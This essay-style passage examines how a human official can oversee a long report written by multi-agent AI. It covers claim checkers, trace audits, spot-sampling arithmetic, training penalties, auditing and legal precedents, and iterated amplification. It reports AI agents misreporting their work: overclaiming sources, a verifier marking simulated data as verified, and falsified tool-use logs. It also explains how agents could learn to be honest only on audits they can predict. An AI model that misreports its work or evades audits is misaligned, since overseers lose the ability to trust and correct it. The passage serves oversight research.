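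In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them on tasks other than reviewing reports. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. These results give some support to the argument that a reviewer who knows more about tutoring than the agents do should improve the report, while one who knows less may reject sound claims and pass false ones.

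In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* a paper with nine major errors planted in it. All the errors concerned research methods, which reviewers are supposed to judge. The reviewers found 2.6 of the nine on average, and training improved this only slightly. The experiment did not involve AI or a long chain of sub-reports, but it suggests that a single expert reading catches far fewer errors than the word "reviewed" implies.

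Experts also miss errors they don't usually look for. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had found invented citations in papers that passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The reviewers knew the field and could have searched for any reference. Presumably few did, because peer reviewers usually judge the methods and results and assume the references are real.

The people who caught the published errors either knew the source in question or had set out to check it, advantages the official lacks. Hirsch and colleagues' students also worked this way, taking about ten minutes a sentence. The official doesn't have to read the whole report like that, but could pick the few claims on which the recommendation depends and ask someone who knows the source to check each one.

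The obvious person to ask about the tutoring report is whoever wrote the evaluation. If the official asked whether the study found two extra months of progress among primary pupils, its author could answer in a minute that it covered secondary schools and counted only pupils who finished the course. But the orchestrator dropped the link to the evaluation, so the official would first have to find out who wrote it.

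## Checking claims against their evidence automatically

Software could find the evaluation more easily than the official can, because the mathematics sub-report still links to it. A claim checker is a program, usually built on a language model, that compares each statement in a report with the evidence for it. It can read every sub-report and source, which the official doesn't have time to do.

### One claim from report to source

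The checker first splits the sentence "Tutoring adds two months of progress in primary mathematics" into statements that could be true or false separately: tutoring caused the progress, the gain was two months, the subject was mathematics, and the pupils were in primary school. Without this step, a lenient checker might pass the whole sentence because most of it matches the evaluation.

Next, the checker looks for the passage behind each statement. It would normally follow the citation, but this statement has none, so it searches the sub-reports and finds the matching sentence in the one on mathematics. It then tests whether that sentence supports the claim, which it does, because it also uses the word "primary". A checker that stopped here would report only the missing citation.

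The checker therefore has to trace the claim back another handoff, even though it has passed. It compares the sub-report with the snippet the sub-agent read, finds "two months" and "mathematics" but not "primary", and opens the full evaluation. The evaluation covered secondary schools, which contradicts the claim. It also limits the result to pupils who completed the course. A checker could easily miss that condition, because the sentence in the report doesn't mention completion, so the splitting step produced no statement about it.

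Finally, the checker has to show the official what failed. With only a score such as "94% of claims supported", the official would know that 18 of the 300 claims are in doubt but not whether the recommendation depends on them. A more useful result would place the report's sentence beside the passage from the evaluation, show that the mathematics sub-report introduced the word "primary", and list the other passages that use the figure, including the cost calculation.

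Some systems check claims before the report is finished. In *ProCARE* (2026), a system for automating data studies, every claim needs a certificate that links it to a result, the code that produced the result, the data used and any assumptions. The evidence must also be able to support that kind of claim. A simple comparison of averages might justify "tutored pupils made more progress" but not the causal claim "tutoring adds two months". The system deletes claims that fail or rewrites them as limitations. For an overseer, rewriting is usually better, because a deleted claim leaves no sign that the agents looked for evidence and found none.

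A report also makes claims about the agents' own work, and the evidence for those is the trace. To check "the agents reviewed 240 sources", a program can count the pages that the tools returned and measure how much of each page was included. This doesn't require a language model's judgement, and it would expose the kind of false claim that agents often made on OverclaimBench. It would not show whether an agent understood what it read.

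### How well software finds the faulty step

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, tested whether models can find the errors in a trace. They ran two agent systems, each with three different models, on 465 research questions, producing 2,790 traces. They divided each trace into spans, stretches of work with a single aim, such as checking a date. A span counts as harmful if it introduces, relies on or passes on an unsupported or mistaken judgement that affects the answer. A failed search or a guess that the agent later dropped does not count. Language models proposed harmful spans, and human experts accepted, corrected or added to the proposals. Even among the runs that ended with a correct answer, 36.9% contained a harmful span.

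The TELBench benchmark contains 1,000 traces with errors, which have 12 spans on average. A model has to identify the harmful spans using only the question and the text of the spans.

They also built DRIFT, a method for auditing a trace claim by claim. It first lists the agent's claims, recording where each one appears, where it begins to affect the answer and which later spans reuse it. It then grades the support for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Finally, it identifies the poorly supported claims that the agent relied on and marks the spans involved as errors. In the tutoring trace, DRIFT should mark both the span where the sub-agent wrote "primary" and the one where the orchestrator repeated it.

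The comparison methods were two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and a plain prompt containing the whole trace. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of marked spans that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful spans that the method marks). The last two columns show the share of traces in which the method identified the earliest error.

| Model | F1: plain prompt | F1: Codex | F1: Claude Code | F1: DRIFT | First error: plain prompt | First error: DRIFT |
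|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.5% | 12.1% | 20.2% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 34.5% | 37.7% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 24.3% | 29.8% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

DRIFT scored 17 to 33 points higher than the plain prompt. The coding agents helped much less and sometimes did worse than the prompt, so the gain seems to come from tracking claims rather than just from giving the model more steps.

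Finding the first error remains difficult. Picking one of 12 spans at random would be right about 8% of the time, and DRIFT was right 20% to 24% of the time. Wang, Feng and colleagues write that their method improves both measures by up to 30 points, but the largest overall gain for first errors in the table is 13.4 points. Finding the first error matters more to a developer, who wants to repair the system, than to the official, who can distrust a claim without knowing which agent introduced the error.

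The official would care more about recall. On the 400 hardest traces, DRIFT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found only 41% of the harmful spans, so an unmarked span could easily contain an error. TELBench includes only traces with known errors, so it can't show how often DRIFT would raise a false alarm about sound work. Its questions also have short answers. Writing a ministry report with twelve sub-agents would produce a much longer trace, and DRIFT's scores fell as traces became more complex.

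### Graphs that link claims to evidence

Once a checker has followed a claim back, the overseer needs a way to see the path. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that draws this path as a graph. The tool runs beside an agent and saves its messages, tool calls and results. It then groups these records into units of work, such as one command and its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result. Labelled arrows show that a step "uses" a file, "produces" a table or is "checked_by" a test, or that a finding "supports" a claim. A reviewer can start at a claim, follow the arrows backwards and open the original records.

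In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a software library for analysing networks. The agent checked how the library handles missing points in a network only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and a test for it. The agent's final message reported one passing test run, but a reviewer could use the graph to see which test had covered which behaviour.

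The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested gave a green tick to requirements that the agent claimed to have met. LEDGER improves on this by starting from recorded tool calls. However, a language model still decides which records belong together and which arrows to draw, so a "supports" arrow can be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the original records visible beside the graph. They report two demonstrations but no test with reviewers, so nobody yet knows whether the graph helps people catch more errors or only makes them more confident.

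Numbers allow a firmer link because a program can store the calculation behind them. *VeriGraph* (2026) ties each figure in a data report to the computation that produced it. In one example, a report on card payments with about twenty numerical claims, two slightly different statements about the hour when fraud peaked turned out to depend on overlapping calculations. That inconsistency is hard to see in prose. In the tutoring report, the official could trace the €200 per month of progress to the two figures behind it, but would still have to notice that they cover different pupils.

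### When agents have the evidence and ignore it

A checker is useful only if somebody acts on what it finds. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded where the error entered, how it spread, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, and what the agents did about it.

Errors tended to enter early. In the larger of the two collections, the median error appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the errors were usually poor decisions or invented facts. Across all 95 runs, agents reused the faulty plan or belief a median of five times before the failure became visible. Some reuses were handoffs between agents, and others were later steps by the same agent.

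In 68 of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Detecting problems did not help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any of the 95 runs fully removed the faulty plan or belief, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the orchestrator noticed that the agents were stuck in a loop and changed the next action, but kept the belief that had caused it. The same could happen when the official sends the tutoring report back. If the orchestrator deletes "primary" from the summary but leaves the cost calculation alone,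 the error remains. Restarting from an earlier point may not help. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it.

These results probably understate how useful detection is, because the study included only failed runs, and a run in which the agents detected and fixed their error would usually have succeeded. Even in these failed runs, the agents fixed some errors. In 11 runs, human annotators had blamed an earlier step than this study did, and most of those earlier steps were real errors that the agents later fixed.

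The study also considered which controls could have caught each error. A separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of the failures, and task rules fixed at the start could have caught 67%. Rechecking beliefs against the outside world could have caught 43%, and recording the source of every stored fact could have caught 38%. These are estimates, because the researchers did not rerun any task with a control in place. A language model did all the annotation, and no human has yet checked a sample of it. In the runs that had a human label for where the error began, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time.

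### Checking between stages or at the end

If errors enter early and agents keep reusing them, it makes sense to check each sub-report before the orchestrator reads it. The assembled report has one claim for every 40 words. At the same density, the twelve sub-reports contain about 1,500 claims, five times as many. A checker that wrongly flagged 5% of sound claims would raise up to 15 false alarms on the final report and up to 75 more on the sub-reports. At ten minutes per alarm, the official could not deal with even the first 15 in the 132 minutes left after reading. But the sub-agents can deal with the sub-report alarms themselves between stages.

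Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report results from a commercial system that works this way. As agents produce the code and charts for a financial analysis, critic agents review them between stages and can send work back. Another critic reviews the final output. Of 522 sessions with customers, 392 needed correction. The critics between stages resolved 344 of these (88%), and the final critic resolved seven of the remaining 48 (15%). Customers rejected the other 41. Repeated attempts accounted for 38.6% of the cost of the 392 sessions.

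The gap between 88% and 15% exaggerates the advantage of checking early. The final critic saw only the errors that the others had missed, which were probably harder to catch. Many of the early errors were faults in code, some of which show up when the code runs, unlike a wrong word in a sub-report. A session also counted as a success if the customer accepted the result, even if it was wrong. A fair test would give the same faulty work to a system with critics only between stages and to one with a critic only at the end, then compare both results with known answers.

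Early review can also hide information from the overseer. In this system, an agent higher up receives only the approved work, without the history of failed attempts. A sub-report that passed on its fourth try may deserve a closer look, but the official could not tell it from one that passed on its first.

Fixed rules can also check claims, without a language model. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a system that tests every handoff against such rules. In one example, an agent offers a 40% discount when the contract allows at most 10%, and the system blocks the invoice. At the ministry, a rule could require every per-pupil figure to state whether it counts pupils enrolled or pupils who completed, and forbid dividing one kind by the other. This would stop the €200 error. The false claim about primary pupils would still pass unless somebody had also written a rule about school type.

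Elina tested the system on six simulated workflows with planted errors. Scores were 8% to 29% higher with the rules in five workflows and about the same in the sixth, counting only runs that finished or stopped because of a confirmed defect. But 35 of the system's 94 stops were false alarms caused by faults in the checks. When Elina counted stops without a confirmed defect as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with the rules than without them. An earlier version of the paper reported gains in all six, because the scoring for three of them gave full marks for any stop before the final output. Elina's company developed the system, so a correction that makes it look worse is a reason to trust the revised results more.

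Late corrections may even make matters worse when agents keep revising one another's work. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyses this mathematically. In a simplified version with one shared number, a verifier subtracts a fraction β of the error it sees in each round, but it sees the error from d rounds earlier:

next error = current error − β × (error d rounds ago)

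For a delay of d rounds, where d is at least 1, the error shrinks to zero only if β is below 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)). This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five.

Suppose tutoring's true gain is two months, the draft has said three for several rounds, and the verifier subtracts the full error (β = 1) with a delay of two rounds. The figure then goes from 3 to 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6. The first correction makes the figure right, but the verifier is still responding to old drafts, so it keeps lowering the figure and later raises it too far. Smaller corrections or a faster verifier would prevent this.

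The evidence that real agents behave like this is limited. When an outside program calculated the corrections and told agents to follow them, estimates varied more with a longer delay in five of six models. In a larger test, which used 400 factual questions and a language model as verifier, Itkin could not establish whether delay made errors more or less variable, largely because agents often declined to answer. A research system that passes on each sub-report only once has no such loop. Late checking does simpler harm there, because the orchestrator has by then built the cost calculation on the wrong figure.

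Itkin also proposes a rule for choosing which agents to correct when there are too few verifiers for all of them. The rule places verifiers one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances would push the agents from the truth. In a simulated network of 15 agents with eight verifiers, the rule reduced this measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most connections. Nobody has tested the rule on language models, and the calculation assumes that verifiers are always right.

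### Errors that pass the check

A claim can be fully supported by a bad source. If the staffing sub-agent correctly copied the number of available tutors from a tutoring company's brochure, the claim would pass at every handoff. So would findings that depend on a flawed national data set. DRIFT's scores don't cover such cases, because TELBench includes only errors that can be detected from the trace alone. Somebody has to judge the quality of the sources separately, and 240 are too many for the official.

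Omissions are harder still to check, because a missing statement has no citation to test. A checker could start from the sub-reports and look for findings that the final report leaves out. But a report a fifth as long should leave out most of the 1,500 claims, so the checker would need a narrower rule, such as flagging any omitted condition on a figure that the report kept. Even this rule would miss the condition about pupils who dropped out, because the search tool cut it before the sub-agent wrote anything. To catch it, the checker would have to apply the rule to the original evaluation. It would still miss the question about student tutors, because no sub-agent was asked to study it.

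A checker that uses the same model as the writer may also repeat the writer's mistakes or introduce new ones. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues gave a model a set of accounts with a $40 discrepancy. They asked it to verify its work in five trials where it had found the discrepancy, and in three of them it changed its correct answer to a wrong one. Five trials are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Their system uses models from different companies for writing and criticism, but Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies still share many errors. Giving the checker different evidence may help more. The snippet left out the fact that half the pupils had dropped out, so even an independent model could not learn it without the full evaluation, where almost any model could find it.

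All of this depends on the trace being accurate. *Soei* (2026) describes a log that exposes later tampering. Each entry includes a code calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry breaks every code that follows. But this protects false entries as well as true ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had falsified records of tool use. The log is safest if the program that runs the tools writes it and the agents cannot add to it. It should also point to saved copies of the web pages the agents read, because *Soei* stores only codes for the files and the pages may change later.

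Even an accurate trace can fail to show where a claim came from. In the data that Wang, Wen and colleagues used, a content filter stopped the orchestrator in 25 of one system's 58 runs, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A checker that tried to trace such an answer to its source would find none, and it should report this to the overseer as a failed check rather than skip the claim.

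## Spot checks and the rules for signing off other people's work

After an automatic check, the official still has to decide whether to approve the report and may want to verify some claims personally. Reading the report leaves 132 minutes, enough to check 22 of its 300 claims at six minutes each. That is quick, since Hirsch and colleagues' students took about ten. The conclusions the official can draw depend on which 22 claims they choose.

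### What a random sample can show

Suppose 15 of the 300 claims are false and the official picks 22 at random. The chance that the first one is true is 285/300. If it is, 284 of the remaining 299 are true, so the chance for the second is 284/299, and so on down to 264/279 for the last. Multiplying the 22 fractions gives a 31% chance that all the chosen claims are true, which leaves a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim. For a report with N claims, K of them false, and a sample of n, the formula is:

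chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of size a. To raise the chance to 95%, the official would have to check about 53 claims, which would take more than five hours.

A single false claim is harder to find. If only the claim about primary pupils is false, the formula reduces to n/N, so the chance of finding it is 22/300, or about 7%. A 95% chance would require checking 285 of the 300 claims. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a report was prepared carelessly, but a poor way to find a single mistake that would change the recommendation.

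Even if all 22 claims pass, the report could still contain quite a few errors. If 36 claims were false, a random sample of 22 would miss all of them 5.4% of the time, and if 37 were false, 4.9% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the highest rate at which a clean sample would still occur at least 5% of the time, which here is 36/300, or 12%. A common shortcut for a clean sample is to divide 3 by the sample size, which gives about 14%. The bound does not mean that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 12%, because that probability also depends on how often reports like this one contain errors.

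These figures assume that the official recognises every false claim they check. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study caught only 54% of wrong answers. At that rate, the official's chance of catching at least one of the 15 false claims falls from 69% to 46%, and the upper bound after a clean sample rises from 12% to 23%.

### Clustered errors and important claims

Suppose the report has twelve sections, one for each sub-report, with 25 claims in each. The table shows the chance that 22 checks find at least one false claim. In the second column, the 15 false claims are spread across the sections, with one or two in each. In the third, they are all in one section. In the last row, none of them is among the claims the official considers most important.

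| How the official picks 22 claims | 15 false claims, spread evenly | 15 false claims in one section | One decisive false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole report | 69% | 69% | 7% |
| One or two at random from each section | 69% | 81% | 7% |
| All from one random section | 91% | 8% | 7% |
| The 15 most important, then 7 at random | 32% | 32% | 100% if among the 15, otherwise 2% |

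Clustering of errors makes no difference to a random sample from the whole report, because every claim has the same chance of selection, but it matters a great deal if the official concentrates on one section. Taking one or two claims from each section is safer. This works as well as a fully random sample when errors are spread evenly, and better when one sub-agent made most of them.

Clustering can also make a clean sample more reassuring. Suppose one report in ten has 150 false claims and the others have none, which still averages 15 per report. A report with 150 false claims would pass 22 random checks about once in ten million times, so a clean sample would make it very unlikely that the official has one of those reports. If the official does find a false claim, they should distrust the other claims that depend on the same source or sub-agent. Repetition also makes a false claim easier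 to catch. If the false claim about primary pupils appears in five sentences, a random sample has a 32% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 7% if it appears in only one.

Sampling by importance is the only method in the table with a good chance of finding a decisive error. The official could start from the recommendation and work backwards through the calculation of €200 per month of progress to the figures it uses. But the official has to choose the 15 claims well, and an orchestrator asked to choose them might leave out a claim whose significance it had missed. Only the seven random checks can be used to estimate how many of the other 285 claims are false, and each false claim found among the seven would represent about 41 false claims in the 285.

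None of these methods can select a claim that the report leaves out. To look for omissions, the official would have to sample the sub-reports instead.

### Checks that change behaviour

A spot check can only find errors already in a report, but repeated audits can also prevent errors in later ones. Economists analyse tax evasion in the same way, by comparing what an evader saves with the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty.

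Suppose a developer trains research agents with a reward of 1 for every claim that looks acceptable. Reading a source properly takes effort that an agent could have used to earn another 0.2. An auditor checks a random share p of the claims, recognises a fabricated one with probability s, and takes away an amount L. Fabricating a claim then earns less than honest work only if:

p × s × L > 0.2

If the auditor checks 22 claims in 300 and recognises every fabrication, L has to be more than 2.7, so the developer would have to withhold the reward of 1 and add a penalty of more than 1.7. If the auditor recognises only 54% of fabrications, L has to be more than 5. Mistakenly penalising honest claims weakens the deterrent further, because honest work then carries a risk too. If auditors penalise a share a of honest claims, s − a replaces s in the formula.

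Training moves a model towards whatever earns more reward on average, so the penalty works even if the model doesn't understand or fear it. A developer can therefore check only a small share of the claims, provided that the model can't tell which ones will be checked. An auditor can spend an hour on each of those and open every source, which would be impossible for all 300 claims.

This approach fails if the audits are predictable, because a model that can recognise audited tasks may learn to be honest only on those. It also fails if the auditors consistently miss the same kind of error. Penalties can also discourage honesty. If an agent is penalised as much for admitting that it could not open a study as for inventing a result, it has no incentive to admit the gap, so the developer would have to penalise an admitted gap less than a hidden one.

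Rare behaviour is also difficult to deter. If an agent fabricates a decisive figure in one episode out of 1,000, and the auditor checks 7.3% of claims at random, training will penalise the fabrication only about once in 13,600 episodes. A larger penalty makes up for this on average, but a few very large penalties give a noisy training signal. If a single undetected error is catastrophic, no later penalty can undo the damage.

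Someone who checks only one report can't rely on deterrence. The ministry's sub-agents stop running when the report is finished, and the official's verdict does not change the model unless the developer uses it for training. A ministry that buys 40 reports a year is better placed because it can audit eight at random and write a penalty for fabricated evidence into the contract. The penalty falls on the company selling the reports, which can change the system and wants the contract renewed.

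### How auditors rely on other auditors

Financial auditors have long had to sign off work they did not do. A multinational company publishes one set of accounts for the whole group, but local firms may audit its subsidiaries. *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out how the group auditor should use the work of these component auditors. It applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2023.

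The group auditor first assesses where the combined accounts could be seriously wrong, then decides which parts of the group to audit and who should audit them. They may do some of the work centrally, for example where several subsidiaries share an information system. At the ministry, this would mean checking the national test data once instead of asking each sub-agent whether its study looks sound.

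The next step is to set limits on error. Auditors call a misstatement material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. Errors too small to matter in each subsidiary can add up to a material one, and the standard calls the probability of this "aggregation risk". To reduce the risk, the group auditor sets a separate amount for each component, the "component performance materiality", to guide the audit work there.

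The same arithmetic applies to the tutoring report. Suppose the ministry would reject the programme if a month of progress cost more than €250, and the report estimates €200 from three figures. If correcting each figure would raise the estimate by 8%, the true cost is about €252 and the recommendation is wrong, although an 8% error in only one figure would not have changed it. To keep the cost below €250, the official could allow each correction to raise the estimate by no more than about 7.7%.

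The group auditor also directs and supervises the component auditors and reviews their work. Other qualified team members can do some of these tasks, but the partner in charge remains accountable for meeting the standard. The partner must be involved enough to judge whether the team's important judgements and conclusions are appropriate, but need not repeat every test. The standard also requires two-way communication, so that a component auditor can raise a problem the group auditor did not ask about. Many multi-agent systems lack such a channel between sub-agents.

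Before accepting the audit, the partner must decide whether the team can expect to obtain enough evidence. If the group's own management restricts access too severely for the auditor to give an opinion, the auditor must refuse the job or withdraw. Where the law does not allow this, the auditor must do what work is possible and then "disclaim an opinion", which means stating publicly that they cannot give one. Similarly, an official whose research tool provides only the final report and a list of sources could tell the minister which of the decisive figures they were unable to check, rather than approve the report without comment.

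Group auditors rely on component auditors partly because of what they know about them. According to *The changing nature of group audits*, guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, group auditors consider a firm's accreditation, reputation, past performance on the group audit and quality review grades. Component auditors also work under ethical rules, including rules on independence from the company they audit. If their usual rules are not strict enough, the group auditor may need to arrange extra training or do more of the work itself. Chartered Accountants Ireland explains that component auditors belong to the engagement team, so the partner in charge of the group audit is responsible for their work.

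AI sub-agents lack most of these supports. They hold no licence that a regulator could withdraw, and nobody can sue them for negligence. Depending on the contract, the ministry may have a claim against the company that sells the system, but that gives the sub-agent no professional duty. Sub-agents are not independent in the auditors' sense either. They take their instructions from the orchestrator whose report they support, and they often run on the same model, so they share its errors. The company that sells the system also earns more if customers accept its reports.

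A record of past performance is the easiest support to recreate for AI. The ministry could keep the results of its spot checks and learn, for example, that sub-agents usually copy costs correctly but often confuse the groups of pupils those costs apply to. But if the developer replaced the model, the record might no longer apply. Licences and liability do not guarantee careful work either, since some consulting firms' reports have contained invented sources.

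### The one who decides must hear

American courts considered a similar problem in the 1930s, after a cabinet secretary signed a decision based on more evidence than he could easily read. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The law allowed this only after a "full hearing". The agents brought 50 lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence or their arguments and knew about the case only from talking to his staff.

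The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that the agents must have a chance to prove that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. If that was true, his order was invalid, because "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary had taken responsibility for the decision, but only an assistant had heard the oral argument. The court said it would have been a different question if the assistant had made the decision himself. The ministry can't solve its problem by delegating the decision to the orchestrator, which has read the sub-reports but can't take responsibility for what the minister does.

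To "hear" a case, whoever made the decision had to "consider and appraise the evidence which justifies" the findings. The Secretary did not have to sit through the testimony; an examiner could collect the evidence, competent subordinates could have it "sifted and analyzed" for him, and the parties could argue in writing. The order stated that the Secretary had carefully considered the entire record, but the judges refused to treat that statement as proof, since otherwise an official could satisfy the law "by mere assertion". Overseers should likewise not treat an AI report's claim that its agents reviewed 240 sources as proof that they did.

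The case returned two years later with evidence of what the Secretary had done. The record had about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift", read the agents' written arguments and a transcript of the oral argument at home, and discussed the proposed findings with his staff. He then accepted all 180 findings, changing only some of the rates. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, but it still struck down the order because the officials who wrote the findings had also argued the government's case, and the agents had no chance to see the findings or object before he signed.

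The Secretary relied on a summary, as the ministry's official does, but his came from the livestock agents' written arguments. The agents opposed lower fees, so they had good reason to point out evidence against them. The official's summary comes from the system that made the recommendation. Sending the draft to the people who wrote the main evaluations, or to someone who opposes the extension, would give the official something closer to what the Secretary had. It would also give those people a chance to object, which the livestock agents were denied.

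A later U.S. Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), limited how far anyone can investigate such a decision. After the Secretary's order was struck down, new proceedings had to settle what fees had been reasonable between 1933 and 1937. The agents challenged the new order too, and their lawyers questioned the Secretary in court about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The Court said that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". The justices compared it to questioning a judge about how he reached a verdict, which they thought would destroy judicial responsibility.

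Together, these rulings require the person who decides to consider the evidence but make it hard for outsiders to find out whether they did. They apply to proceedings that resemble a trial, which the 1936 opinion distinguishes from ordinary executive decisions. Extending a tutoring programme would probably count as an ordinary decision even in the United States, but the ministry can still adopt the 1936 test as its own standard. The official would then have to read the evidence behind each finding that justifies the recommendation, but could leave the other sub-reports to the agents. The official should write down at the time which evidence they read, because nobody may be able to ask later.

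### An outline that nobody checked

*Lacey v. State Farm* shows how AI-assisted work can go unchecked when one team of professionals trusts another. According to a 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the same client in an insurance dispute. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the text. They did not know that the outline came from AI and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing the brief.

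About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, at least two of the cited authorities did not exist, and several quotations were false. A spot check would probably have exposed the problem. With nine bad citations among 27, checking three at random gives a 72% chance of finding at least one, and checking five gives 89%.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, discovered the errors. He had found some of the authorities persuasive and looked them up to learn more. In effect, he sampled by importance, checking the citations most likely to influence his decision. He wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

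Wilner told the lawyers that he could not confirm two of the authorities. Later that day, K&L Gates sent a revised brief that omitted those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. In the covering email, the firm thanked him for catching two errors "inadvertently included" and said that the citations had been "addressed and updated", but did not mention AI. The lawyers had treated the two errors as isolated mistakes when they were good evidence that the rest of the research was unreliable. The official would make the same mistake by correcting one false claim about pupils and then approving everything else from that sub-agent.

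Wilner refused to consider any of the client's briefs on the issue and denied her request for documents. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, including $26,100 for his own fees in dealing with the problem. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of procedure, a lawyer who submits a document certifies its legal arguments after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Wilner concluded that the lawyers' conduct as a group was "tantamount to bad faith", but he did not penalise any of them individually, partly because they had admitted their mistakes and apologised. He said the sanctions were meant to deter other lawyers. Deterrence is more likely to work on law firms than on a sub-agent, because firms remember sanctions and can change how they work.

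The ABA Journal reports that the lawyer who wrote the outline took responsibility in a sworn statement, saying that the problem began when he didn't tell his colleagues where it came from. If they had known, they might have checked it more carefully. The ministry's official already knows that the whole report came from AI, but also needs to know which claims someone has checked, and against what.

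### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The rules for auditors and lawyers put the duty on the person who signs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, first puts a duty on the providers of high-risk AI systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. They should enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

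Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Neither article specifies how much of the underlying evidence an overseer has to read. An interface that showed only a polished report would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that people can interpret the output correctly, but a long activity log that nobody has time to read might appear to satisfy it.

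These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

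The ministry's research tool would probably not count as high-risk even then. In education, the Act's list covers systems that decide on admission, assess pupils, watch for cheating in tests or determine what level of education a person can access. A tool that reports on whether to extend a programme does none of these things, although a system that chose which pupils should get a tutor might qualify.

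Article 14's one strict rule about checking applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. If each person catches 54% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 79%. They will catch fewer if a misleading photograph leads both to make the same mistake.

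In a spot check of a long report, a second person is more useful if they check different claims from the first. If 15 of the 300 claims are false and two officials each recognise 54% of the errors they see, they have a 60% chance of catching at least one error when both check the same 22 claims. The chance rises to 72% when each checks a different 22.

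## Judging a whole through smaller judgements

Two officials who check 22 different claims each still leave 256 of the report's 300 claims unchecked, and neither learns whether the report left something out. Since 2018, researchers have explored a more ambitious approach, in which the overseer asks AI assistants smaller questions about the work, such as which pupils the mathematics figure covers, and judges the whole from their answers. People supervise those assistants in the same way, with help from assistants that answer still smaller questions. This continues until the questions are small enough for a person to judge the answers unaided.

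The two main versions, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, are methods for training a model. The ministry's official has only one report to approve, but could use the same structure without training a model.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses Amplify^H(X) to denote a person, H, working with several copies of a model, X. If H is asked whether to extend a tutoring programme, H might ask one copy how much pupils gained. If H learns from the answer that half of them dropped out, H can ask the next copy for the cost per pupil who finished. H then combines the answers.

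Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every sub-question, sub-answer and final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H's part of the work.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, without the person.
4. X learns to give those final answers directly, without asking any sub-questions.

At first X answers at random, so H effectively works alone. Once X has learned the easy answers, it can help H answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which H, with X's help, also inspects X from time to time during training.

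One of the five test tasks shows how X becomes able to answer harder questions. A table links each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find which item is reached from a given start after a given number of moves. To find the item 32 moves ahead, H asks X which item is 16 moves from the start, then asks which item is 16 moves from that one. Each round of learning can therefore double the number of moves X can handle.

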